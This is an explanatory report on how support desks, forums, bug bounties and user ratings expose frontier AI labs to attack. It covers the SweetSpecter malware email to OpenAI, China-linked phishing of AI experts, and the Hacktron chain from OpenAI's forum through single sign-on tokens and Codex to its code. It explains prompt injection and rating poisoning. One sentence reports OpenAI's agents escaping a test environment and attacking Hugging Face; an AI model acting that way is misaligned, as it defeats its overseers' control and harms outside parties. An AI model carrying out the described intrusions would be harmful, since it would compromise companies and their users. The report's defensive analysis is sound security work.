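# User support and feedback channels as attack surfaces for frontier AI developers

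## The public channels and what lies behind them

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Labs hold secrets that rivals, criminals and foreign governments want. They also sell to the public, so they receive messages from strangers every day. Customers ask for refunds, security researchers report flaws, and users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer.

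A public channel is any route by which a person outside the company can send it text, files, reports or ratings. Security engineers use the term attack surface for all the points at which an outsider can try to get into a system or interfere with it. Public channels are part of that surface because attackers can use them too. What happens after a message arrives depends on the people who read it, the programs that process it, and everything those people and programs can reach.

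In 2024, attackers sent malware to OpenAI staff in a fake support request. More recently, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, gained access to OpenAI's internal code through its help forum. CBS News covered the firm in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*.

### What there is to lose

The best-known asset is the model weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model consists of large sets of numbers, called weights, and code that interprets and uses them. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the model predicts well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the lab's safeguards, and the lab cannot take the copy back.

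A thief who steals code or research showing how a lab designs or trains its models can't run the lab's model, but may save a good deal of time in building another. This knowledge is also harder to protect than the model itself, because researchers have to discuss it, so it turns up in documents, code comments and chat messages.

Staff accounts matter because of the systems they give access to. Many companies use single sign-on (SSO), which lets a person log in to several services with one account. This lets the company enforce strict login checks in one place and cut off a departing employee everywhere at once, but a thief who takes over such an account may get into the company's email, chat and code.

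User records also lie behind these channels. They include names, email addresses, payment details and conversations, which can be the most sensitive part. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a troubled ChatGPT update that year, remarked on how many people had started to use the product for deeply personal advice.

The last asset is the model's behaviour. An attacker can compromise it without stealing anything, by changing how the model answers, perhaps for everyone who uses it.

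Two old principles of computer security, least privilege and segmentation, keep the loss of one asset from becoming the loss of all of them. Least privilege means giving each person, program or token (a digital key that one program presents to another) only the access its task needs. A support worker needs to see a customer's invoice but not the training code, so if the worker's account can open only invoices, a thief who steals it can't reach the code. Segmentation means dividing systems and identities so that control of one does not give control of another. With good segmentation, the login for the company chat does not work on the machines that store the weights.

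### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system

One incident shows how separate these assets can be. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times first reported the theft in July 2024, citing two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The Star also ran the story, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

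According to them, the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies. The hacker did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI, which implies that the weights were safe. The code behind those systems did not leak either, and the hacker stole no information about customers or partners, so the known loss among the assets above is research.

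OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner information had been taken, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was acting alone, without links to any foreign state. A spokesperson later told Fox Business that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*).

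The executives seem to have judged the severity of the incident by who the hacker was and whose data was taken, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, judged it by what a more capable intruder could have done. He sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China's government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him but said the memo had nothing to do with his dismissal, according to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024).

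If the two sources are right, some form of segmentation between the chat system and the training systems kept someone with access to the forum from reaching the models. It did not protect the research, because employees had posted it in the forum.

Neither the two sources nor the spokesperson explained how the hacker got in, so the incident is not evidence of an attack through a public channel. It does illustrate that when a lab announces after an incident that its weights are safe, the statement may be true and still leave out a serious loss.

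### Following a message inside

#### Support desks and forums

An Anthropic subscriber who thinks they were charged twice for the same bill can open a messenger window, pick an issue from a list and describe it to Fin, an AI support bot from an outside company, Intercom, according to Anthropic's *How to get support*. Intercom's *AI-first by design*, a marketing piece that quotes Anthropic's own support lead, reports that Fin not only quotes help pages but also retrieves live account data and translates error codes from Anthropic's internal systems. It resolves 57% of the conversations it handles, or 40,000 to 50,000 a month.

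If Fin can't resolve a request, it passes the conversation to Anthropic's Product Support team. By this point the request has a support ticket, which records its messages and attachments. The team's reply appears in the messenger and in the subscriber's email. The subscriber can answer by email and copy in a colleague, whose replies join the same conversation. One ticket may therefore hold text from several senders, including some who never logged in.

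Outside companies also help run some of the user support. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policy pages, keeps a copy of Anthropic's July 2026 list of outside data processors. Under user support, Anthropic lists Intercom, Nutun in South Africa, Boldr in Canada and the error-tracking firm Sentry. In June 2026, OpenAI listed five such companies for its business customers: Intercom, Salesforce, Pylon Labs, TaskUs and Accenture. Salesforce may process the data in 19 countries. OpenAI says these firms receive only what a customer chooses to share in the support case. That limits what they receive, but people with a problem tend to share a lot.

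OpenAI also uses support tickets internally, and it receives millions a year. OpenAI (2025) describes an AI support system that began by answering questions and went on to handle refunds, invoices and incident lookups. Support staff flag conversations for use as tests of the system, and they contribute datasets for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. In a companion piece, OpenAI (2025) describes a research assistant in which the model GPT-5 summarises raw tickets for anyone in the company who asks a question in plain language. A product manager who has never opened the support desk can therefore read a model's summary of a stranger's complaint. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may also train models on support conversations if the user has left training switched on.

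A help forum adds one more program, the website software that stores the posts and handles logins for both users and any employees who reply.

#### Vulnerability reports

A researcher who finds a security flaw in an OpenAI product can report it through a Bugcrowd page or by email, both listed in a contact file that OpenAI publishes. Bugcrowd is a company that runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws under published rules. It manages submissions and rewards for OpenAI.

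The next step is triage, the first sorting of incoming reports by validity, urgency and owner. Under the 2024 rules, most findings got an initial priority from Bugcrowd's standard rating scale, and OpenAI could then change that priority. For vulnerability reports generally, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within three business days, and its security team then checks whether the flaw is real and how severe it is. Since March 2026, OpenAI has run a parallel programme for misuse and safety problems that are not security flaws in the ordinary sense. A safety team and a security team sort the submissions, and either can send a report to the other (OpenAI, 2026).

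Validating a report often means repeating what the reporter did, so the employee checking it has to engage with a stranger's material much more closely than a billing clerk does. The stored reports are also worth stealing, because they describe flaws the company may not have fixed yet. OpenAI offers an encrypted route for reporting security incidents, which protects reports in transit but doesn't establish whether the sender is honest.

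#### Red-team and tester programmes

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, so that the failures can be fixed. OpenAI has both its own staff and outsiders red-team frontier models before release. It also runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as a model producing dangerous biological information, and invites researchers to apply. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, members of its Trusted Tester Program explicitly opt in to having their conversations used for training.

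Testers apply to use this channel, and staff decide whom to admit. Those admitted get an account, and their conversations and write-ups go back to the lab, where someone has to reproduce them. There is little public information about that last stage. The channel differs from the others in two ways. The lab gives testers access, sometimes to a model that isn't public yet, and a good finding can itself be dangerous because it may be a working method for getting past a safeguard.

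#### Ratings

When a ChatGPT user rates an answer, for example with a thumbs-up, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may also train on it. It first separates the feedback from the user's ID, which is good for privacy but may make it harder to trace a batch of dishonest ratings to one source.

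Human judgements of model answers, like these, are called preference data when a lab uses them in training. OpenAI says that its model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, helped make the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and impulses. The users were not attacking the model, but the episode shows that public ratings can change a model's behaviour without any employee reading them.

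### Why labs keep the channels open

Developers keep these channels open partly because the law requires some of them. Anthropic's support page directs users in the European Union to the single point of contact under the Digital Services Act, and gives British and Australian users routes for complaints under their national online safety rules. Under privacy law, people in some countries can also object to a model's use of their personal information, and OpenAI has to receive those requests and answer them within legal deadlines.

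A lab can require users to log in before making a request, and for many requests it does, but some customers can't log in. Anthropic lets these people request account deletion, a data export or help with a subscription. For subscription help, it checks details of the account and the payment method. Requests from people who can't log in deserve particular care because an impostor can claim to have lost access just as a real customer would.

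The messages are also useful. When few business customers took up a feature linking ChatGPT to their other software, OpenAI's ticket summaries pointed to a faulty setup process, which engineers could then fix. The case for keeping a channel open is even stronger for vulnerability reports, because closing it leaves the flaws in place and turns away the people who would have reported them.

Partial closures happen. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its rewards programme for open-source software, one of its several reporting channels. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, attributes the pause to a flood of AI submissions, and Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, adds that Google considered many of them invalid.

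### Three routes to harm

A hostile message can deceive the person who reads it. The usual method is spear phishing, a deceptive message written for a particular person or small group using what the attacker knows about the target's job, whereas ordinary phishing sends the same words to thousands of people. Staff who handle public channels are hard to protect from spear phishing because the standard advice is to distrust unexpected messages from strangers, and their job is to read them.

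A message can also exploit software by triggering a flaw in a program that displays, stores or forwards it, even if no one believes what the message says. One such attack is prompt injection, which places text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. A support bot or ticket summariser receives the company's instructions and the stranger's text as a single stream, and the model cannot separate the two with complete reliability. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for such attacks on its agents, the AI products that take actions for a user, if the attacker's text causes a harmful action or leaks the user's data at least half the time. Prompt injection resembles deceiving a person, but the remedy is to engineer limits on what the program can read and do.

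An attack can also work because the company accepts a false message as valid data. If someone submits a dishonest rating through the normal button, the system counts it as designed. This is called data poisoning when the aim is to corrupt training data and so change what a model learns. The same problem occurs outside training whenever a system acts on a claim, such as who owns an account, without asking for proof.

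The distinction matters because different attacks need different defences. Training staff to spot lies doesn't fix a bug in the forum software, and a fully patched forum will still accept a false rating. Segmentation and least privilege are more general, since they limit what an intruder can reach after either deceiving a person or exploiting a program. They do less against false data, because ratings are supposed to reach the training process. Real attacks may also combine routes. An email with a malicious attachment works only if a person believes the story and opens the file, and the computer then runs what is inside.

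## Malware sent to OpenAI staff as a support request

In May 2024, someone posing as a ChatGPT user emailed a small number of OpenAI employees to ask for help with a problem and attached a file containing malware. The main public account is OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published five months later and named after the hacking group it holds responsible. OpenAI suspects the group is based in China.

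SweetSpecter emerged in 2023. According to earlier public reports, it targeted political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. To OpenAI's knowledge, nobody had publicly identified a US AI company among its targets before.

### What the malware would have allowed

An employee who opened the attachment would have seen a document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. This matched the story in the email, so the employee would have had little reason to worry. Meanwhile, on a Windows computer, a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st would have started in the background. This type of malware arrives disguised as something harmless and gives an outsider control of the machine.

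OpenAI says the group could have used that control to run commands, take screenshots and copy data out. Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) adds that the malware can record keystrokes, spy through the webcam and download more malware.

An infected computer's usefulness to the attackers would have depended on whose it was. An intruder who controls a machine can usually use whatever its owner is logged in to, and for a researcher that may include internal chat, documents and code. The 2023 intrusion showed that the chat alone can hold valuable research. The weights would have been at risk only if the employee's computer and logins could reach them, which depends on segmentation and least privilege. As far as anyone has reported, the 2024 emails tested neither of those safeguards.

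### What the defences stopped

OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside source, which it describes only as credible. The source reported that its security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing OpenAI employees at their corporate and personal addresses. OpenAI's security team then contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes.

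The corporate mail filter had therefore blocked the emails without the tip. But filters block many messages, and a blocked email alone doesn't show that a hacking group has targeted a handful of staff and is also emailing their personal accounts. OpenAI does not say whether it had noticed the blocked emails before the tip arrived.

While investigating the emails, OpenAI also found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure. The group had used them to ask about software vulnerabilities, get help debugging code, and find themes that would interest government employees. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that the model had not given the group any capability it couldn't have got from public sources.

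It is harder to assess what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts. OpenAI's specific finding covers only corporate accounts, but in its closing summary the company claims more broadly to have blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes". The narrower finding is safer to rely on, because a company's mail filter normally covers the company's own addresses, not employees' private accounts. OpenAI does not say whether the personal emails arrived, whether anyone opened the attachment, or whether it examined anyone's home computer. It does describe the emails as failed attempts to compromise employee accounts, so presumably it found no sign that one had succeeded. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) also quotes the company's statement about corporate email.

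Security agencies had already warned about this gap. In December 2023, the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, and its partners described a Russian group, Star Blizzard, that wrote mostly to its targets' personal email addresses, possibly to get around the security controls on corporate networks. Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, said attackers can still find sensitive information in personal accounts, "but often with a lower security bar". According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC also thought that people are less guarded when using personal services and more inclined to trust anyone who has their private address.

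A malicious file sent to an employee's personal email can still reach a work laptop if the employee reads personal mail there. If the employee opens the file on a home computer, the attacker gains access to that computer, which may hold a saved work password or enough information about colleagues to make the next email more convincing. In either case, the employer may not find out until the employee or an outsider reports it.

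### Why pose as a user?

The email security company Proofpoint had described the campaign in its *Security Brief* in May 2024. It counted fewer than 10 targets, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to a single leading US AI organisation. Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but it was almost certainly OpenAI. The month, the malware and the name of the attachment all match OpenAI's account, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email.

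Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) pointed out that such narrow targeting is rare. Proofpoint describes the targets as AI experts but gives no job titles. According to Dark Reading, the email asked the recipient either to help with the user's questions or to forward them to the relevant technical staff. This suggests that the attackers were unsure whether they had reached the right people and were happy for the recipients to find those people.

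Forwarding the email would also have made the attack more likely to succeed. The next recipient would have received it from a colleague instead of a stranger, and the colleague would have appeared to have looked at it and thought it worth passing on.

Posing as a user had other advantages. Anyone can be a ChatGPT user, so the attackers didn't have to imitate a particular person or organisation. They wrote from a free email account, which would look suspicious in a message from a bank but is normal for a customer. An attachment would also seem normal, because people who report a fault often include a screenshot or a copy of the error. Staff may also have been receptive to the message, since many people who build a product want to hear when it breaks.

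The story sent to OpenAI's staff also took little effort to invent, since it was only a complaint about ChatGPT. By contrast, in campaigns that used the same malware against governments, the attackers mostly baited their emails with scanned government documents, many connected with foreign ministries and embassies. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, found that most of these documents did not appear to be available on the internet.

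The email was written as a support request but did not go through the support desk. When a stranger emails a researcher directly, no login ties the sender to a customer account, no bot answers first, and no ticket lets anyone else review the request. The researcher may never have been trained to handle customers' files, and probably has access to far more valuable material than a support worker does. At first, only the mail filter and the researcher's judgment can stop the attack, and the company's filter does not check email sent to a private address.

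Staff email addresses are easy to find. Almost all the addresses Proofpoint saw in the SugarGh0st campaigns appeared to be public, and AI researchers commonly print theirs on their papers. Strangers can therefore contact a lab through any published staff address as well as through its help centre.

A support request sent to a researcher instead of the support desk is slightly out of place, because researchers don't normally do customer support. The natural reply is a link to the help centre. A support worker would find the same email unremarkable. Support desks are vulnerable too, and attackers have got malicious attachments into a ticketing system. SweetSpecter seems to have accepted a less natural story to reach a more valuable computer.

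### How firm is the link to China?

Fairly good evidence links the OpenAI emails and earlier SugarGh0st attacks to the same group. Proofpoint traced the malware in the emails to an internet domain that had briefly shared a server with a domain from the earlier campaigns. It had seen only a handful of those campaigns, including ones against a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body.

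Who the group works for is much less certain. When Cisco Talos first reported on SugarGh0st in November 2023, it had low confidence that the operator spoke Chinese. By June 2024 it had raised this to medium confidence, based on the language preferences of the operators, whom it calls SneakyChef, their choice of malware and their targets, which included several foreign ministries. The malware is limited evidence because SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an older program that others can also adapt because a Chinese hacking group made its source code public in 2008. Even a confident finding that the attackers speak Chinese would not establish that they work for the Chinese government.

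Proofpoint confirmed the traces of Chinese in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It tracked the group as UNK_SweetSpecter, a provisional label for activity it has not observed enough to give a permanent number. It thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it couldn't tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

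Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report, on 8 May 2024, that the US government was moving to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The timing may indicate a motive, but the news report is very unlikely to have prompted the campaign, because Proofpoint first observed the malicious attachment that same day and Cisco Talos dates the creation of the domain behind it to March.

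OpenAI's wording is similarly cautious. It calls SweetSpecter a "suspected" China-based adversary, which seems about right on the public evidence. It says the banned ChatGPT accounts "likely" belonged to the group, based on an assessment from a credible source. China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of this kind, as Fiegerman noted.

### Anthropic's name as bait

In February 2026, attackers posing as a senior Anthropic employee wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. They asked for feedback on the US military's use of Claude, a highly controversial subject at the time (Otto, 2026, *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*).

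Proofpoint disclosed this approach in *Hallucinating Credibility* on 1 October 2026 and attributed it to a group it calls TA419. In July, the group had posed as Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House science and technology office, and then as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert.

*Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) describes a campaign whose first emails, sent in July, contained no malicious links. They invited people to join an AI policy committee that did not exist, or to contribute to a Senate committee report on export controls. Only those who replied received a link, which led to a fake Microsoft login page. A filter that looks for malicious files or links would have found nothing in these first emails, whereas the emails to OpenAI's staff carried malware from the start.

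The login page was designed to capture the victim's live session along with the password, so a one-time code would not have kept the attackers out. Proofpoint recommended passkeys, a login method that works only on the genuine website. It also advised people to check unexpected approaches through "another independent medium" (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*). This practice, called out-of-band verification, means confirming a request through a second route that the requester did not choose.

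Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the targets. He received an invitation in Parker's name that "felt slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field, and realised that the sender was an impostor, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026).

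Engler's check worked because Parker is a real person known in the field. A check would also have worked for the Anthropic employee, since the analyst could have called the company. An OpenAI researcher who receives an email from an unknown ChatGPT user has nobody to call. OpenAI could ask which account the complaint is about, but SweetSpecter had ChatGPT accounts, so a valid answer wouldn't show that the attachment was safe.

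Anthropic could do little to block the February email, because the attackers needed nothing from the company except an employee's name. They may still have wanted something that matters to a lab, such as an outside expert's correspondence with its policy staff. Proofpoint thought the group, which approached fewer than 10 people at a handful of organisations, was interested in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". Other attackers have used Anthropic's name far less selectively. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a three-day phishing campaign in April 2026 in which attackers posed as Anthropic's services and sent users false messages about their Claude accounts.

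Proofpoint has tracked TA419 since at least April 2025. It has given the group a permanent number, so it evidently considers TA419 better established than it considered SweetSpecter in 2024. It attributes the activity to China, using the label "China-aligned", based on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets, which fits Chinese intelligence priorities. Parker told Reuters that the allegation made sense. Otto notes that Proofpoint does not directly link the activity to the Chinese government in its report, identify any victims or say whether the group got into any accounts. Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

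Some press coverage went further, including Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, which covered the Proofpoint findings together with an unrelated report and described the groups in both as allegedly "government-backed". The headline names AI firms as targets, but the people listed in the article as recipients of TA419's July emails worked for universities, think tanks and law firms.

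## How researchers went from OpenAI's help forum to its internal code

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code without deceiving anyone, whereas SweetSpecter had to fool an OpenAI employee. The researchers took control of the company's help forum and used it to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. Through one of those accounts, they reached an internal repository, a store of program files and their history.

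Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini got from OpenAI's help forum to its internal code as part of security research, and reported it to OpenAI. *Hacking OpenAI*, which they published under their online handles (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), describes two flaws. One was in the forum software, made by an outside company, Discourse. The other was in OpenAI's single sign-on, and it let someone who controlled a forum take control of accounts.

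### Three days in July

The researchers started examining the forum software on 23 July and stopped testing two days later. The dates and times below come from their own account, except the one for the forum's return.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers begin studying how the forum handles uploaded images |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
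| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They send OpenAI a report through Bugcrowd |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They enter employee accounts, propose a harmless change to OpenAI's code, update their report and stop |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the problem |
| 25 July, no time given | The researchers report the forum flaw to Discourse |
| 27 July | Discourse has its own fix ready, and a notice announces that OpenAI's forum is back |
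| 28 July | Discourse publishes a security advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays a reward and marks the report as resolved |

Jungco (2026) stressed the speed of the work in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*. The 72-hour figure comes from Hacktron and is consistent with the log, because even if the researchers started in the first minute of 23 July, they finished less than 64 hours later.

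But the 72 hours don't include the researchers' preparation. Hacktron had begun looking for flaws at frontier AI companies some time before, and by 23 July the researchers understood OpenAI's services well enough to suspect that the forum's login could lead into other OpenAI products. They targeted the forum to test that idea. A team starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

Accounts also differ on when the researchers told OpenAI. In *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), the Express Tribune writes that they reached the repository before they reported anything. According to the log, they sent the first report at least three and a half hours before they entered any employee's account. They say they continued in order to show the practical impact of what they had reported.

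OpenAI fixed the problem roughly 14 hours after that first report, on a Saturday, well within its target for just acknowledging a report. The researchers had also messaged friends at OpenAI, which may have helped. A hostile intruder would not have alerted the company, and it isn't clear how long OpenAI would then have taken to notice. In 2024, too, OpenAI learned from an outsider that SweetSpecter was emailing its staff.

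### The forum trusted an uploaded image

Like most forums, OpenAI's let members upload images. The server has to process an image before the forum can display it, and Discourse used a third-party component for some of this work. The component had a flaw that let an attacker take control of the server by uploading a specially made image.

The researchers had studied Discourse's own code before and considered it a hard target, so they turned to the components underneath it. The developers of the vulnerable component had changed the faulty code the previous year, but the copy that came with Discourse did not include the change. OpenAI relied on Discourse to keep the forum secure, and Discourse relied on its software supplier to pass on security fixes, so one missing fix was enough to compromise the forum.

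Discourse could have stopped the attack here by processing images in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the server. A malicious image would then have given the researchers control of only the sandbox, and they would have needed another flaw to get out of it. Discourse added a sandbox along with its fix.

Discourse hosted the forum, so the server the researchers had captured was outside OpenAI's own network and gave them no direct path to the machines where OpenAI's engineers work. Without the second flaw, they would have compromised the forum but not reached the company's code. That would still have been a serious incident, since the forum had reached a million members by the end of June.

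A lab can't do much to prevent flaws like the one in the image component. Hacktron later found the same component in Slack, Meta, the business version of GitHub and several popular tools for building websites. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that dozens of major online services were affected. Discourse patched the forums it hosts, but organisations that run the software themselves have to rebuild their installations to be safe. A lab that runs a public forum should probably assume that someone will eventually break into it, and make sure that it holds nothing that would give an intruder access to other systems.

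### The shared login trusted the forum

Visitors to OpenAI's forum could log in by clicking "Sign in with OpenAI", which took them to OpenAI's own login page. After they logged in there, OpenAI's login system used a token to confirm their identity to the forum. One advantage of single sign-on is that the forum never handles OpenAI passwords, so someone who breaks into the forum can't steal them from it.

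The arrangement is safe as long as the token can only be used to log in to the forum. *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that some of the tokens the researchers obtained also worked on other OpenAI services, and that some of these belonged to OpenAI employees. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it responded by narrowing the permissions of the forum's login tokens.

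Under the principle of least privilege, the forum should have had only enough access to identify its visitors, but OpenAI had also given it the means to act as them elsewhere. Anyone who controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who logged in to the forum. Long passwords and one-time codes probably offered no protection, because visitors had already passed those checks by the time the forum received a token.

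According to rootxharsh and colleagues, any user or employee who logged in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts. The forum's million members were not necessarily all exposed, since many members of an old forum rarely visit it, and an attacker may have been able to use only recent logins. But even a small fraction of them would be a large number of people, and a ChatGPT account may contain years of private conversations.

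The forum was useful to the researchers because it received tokens that worked elsewhere. The login flaw didn't depend on images or on Discourse. If OpenAI had also used the same login for an events site or a feedback tool run by another company, and had issued equally broad tokens to it, control of that site would have led to the same accounts. An attacker could have gained that control through a software flaw, a stolen administrator's password, or a dishonest employee at the company hosting the site.

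An employee's ChatGPT account was therefore only as secure as the least secure service that held such a token, which might have been a service that nobody at OpenAI considered sensitive. OpenAI's statement is about the forum's tokens, so it leaves open whether tokens held by other services also gave too much access.

If Discourse had fixed its image processing but OpenAI had left the login alone, the next flaw in the forum software would have exposed the same accounts again. Now that OpenAI has narrowed the login tokens' permissions, the next flaw should expose only the forum. OpenAI could also act without waiting for anyone else, and it confirmed its fix about two days before Discourse had one ready. The 27 July notice that OpenAI's forum was back suggests that the forum had been offline in the meantime, which would have protected visitors while Discourse worked on its fix.

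### From an employee's account to the code

The researchers could now enter the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees who used the forum. Those employees had logged in to a public website with the same accounts they used for work, probably because they clicked the same login button as everyone else when they went to answer customers' questions.

A separate account for public posting would have stopped the researchers at this point, because the account they took over would have had no access to work tools. OpenAI could also have let staff accounts open internal tools only from company computers, so that a token used on any other machine would not have opened them.

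The same accounts gave access to Codex, OpenAI's AI tool for writing and changing software. Codex needs access to a developer's code to be of much use, so people connect it to GitHub, where programmers store and collaborate on code. Bradbury explains that one employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation, the company's shared space there.

Because of the connection, GitHub accepted requests from Codex as if they came from the employee. The employee had authorised this in advance, so the researchers didn't need a GitHub password and only had to give Codex a task. Codex was right to follow its user's instructions, and the failure was in accepting the researchers as that user.

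This makes a coding assistant's account much more valuable to an intruder than an ordinary chat account. In a report quoted by SecurityWeek, the security company BeyondTrust, which had found an unrelated flaw in Codex, described AI coding agents as "live execution environments with access to sensitive credentials and organizational resources". Employees can connect other services too, and Hacktron's researchers noted that an intruder could have reached a connected Slack or email account in the same way.

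OpenAI could have limited the damage by letting Codex open only the repositories that the employee was working on, or by requiring a fresh approval when instructions came from an unfamiliar device. Both measures would make Codex less convenient, since the appeal of such an assistant is that it can explore the code on its own and work without constant interruptions.

The last step was to reach OpenAI's monorepo, a single large repository where the company keeps much of its code for many projects. People familiar with the company's systems told Yicai that it contains a great deal of code connected with OpenAI's algorithms and software, and could count as a store of the company's secret recipes. The researchers had Codex open a pull request there, which is a proposal to change the code that colleagues normally review before anyone adds it to the working version. The proposal was harmless, and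 it proved that the researchers had the access they described.

Code review is a good defence against an intruder who wants to alter a company's software. As far as anyone has reported, this intrusion didn't test that defence, because the researchers weren't trying to get a change accepted. Review doesn't stop an intruder from reading the code. To protect against that, a company has to divide its code so that each employee can see only part of it. This conflicts with the purpose of a monorepo, which engineers like because they can search all the code in one place and reuse one another's work.

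### How much the researchers reached

According to Hacktron's post, the researchers compromised the ChatGPT accounts of "multiple" employees and then used one employee's Codex to open the pull request. This is compatible with both press accounts, although The Hacker News describes the takeover of several employees' accounts and Bradbury mentions one.

How much code the researchers saw is less clear. They say they chose a pull request as proof to avoid learning anything sensitive. OpenAI reviewed the GitHub activity and found the pull request, along with limited reading of private code and metadata (information about a repository, such as file names and dates), but no wholesale access to its code.

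These statements probably describe the same events. Codex has to read some of a repository before it can propose a change, and GitHub would record that reading even if no researcher looked at the files. Yicai goes slightly further, saying the researchers were able to read some files through ChatGPT. That doesn't mean they did, and OpenAI's review supports the view that very little code was involved.

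The researchers did not reach any model weights, and the people who described the monorepo to Yicai said it doesn't contain them. Whether an intruder could have gone from the code to the weights depends on how OpenAI separates the two, and the researchers stopped long before they could have found out. They also did not report opening anyone's Slack messages or email, and they describe that access as theoretical.

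CBS News presented the case as showing how vulnerable frontier labs are. That seems fair for OpenAI's code, since a thief with the same access could have kept reading it for as long as the access lasted. The case provides no evidence about whether the model weights were vulnerable, and little about other labs, whose logins may work quite differently.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI narrowed the permissions of the forum's tokens and cancelled the affected tokens and login sessions. The cancellation was necessary because narrowing the permissions of new tokens doesn't always weaken old ones, and someone else might have held copies. OpenAI thanked the researchers and paid them $6,500 for the flaw in its own login, but pointed out that its rules had excluded the forum from testing.

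The company also carried out a wider security review. According to Yicai, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had at one stage moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that they had found and fixed some serious problems. Not all of this was due to Hacktron. OpenAI also had reason to worry because its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Brockman discusses that incident in *The Defender's Window*, where he urges companies to find their weaknesses before attackers do.

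In early November, OpenAI announced that researchers from another security firm, Cathedral, would use its models to test its defences. Four days later, it said that Hacktron would test the connections between its systems and outside services, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Those connections are the right place to look because, in July, the forum's connection to the login and Codex's connection to GitHub both gave an intruder more access than their users needed.

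### What Claude contributed

Anthropic's Claude did much of the technical work on the first flaw. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum software and asked it to inspect the image component for security problems. According to Yicai, this was a special version of the model for qualified security researchers. Claude found that the component lacked some security fixes, and this led the researchers to the flaw.

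To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working method of turning the flaw into control of the server. Writing a reliable one can take an expert a long time. Opus 4.8 couldn't produce an exploit that worked dependably against a standard installation of Discourse. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to get a working exploit overnight.

Yicai dates the release to the evening of 25 July and the exploit to the following day. Those dates can't be right if the researchers controlled the forum by 06:00 UTC on the 25th, as their log records. For researchers in India, 06:00 UTC was late morning, which fits well with a model working through the previous night.

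The comparison between the two models is unusually direct because the same people worked on the same flaw within a couple of days, and the main thing that changed was the model. But it is a single attempt, and Opus 5 could build on whatever the researchers had learned from the earlier failures. Nobody knows how long they would have needed to finish with the older model or by hand. Still, it is reasonable to think that the new model saved them a good deal of work, and that without it they would not have reached OpenAI's code that weekend.

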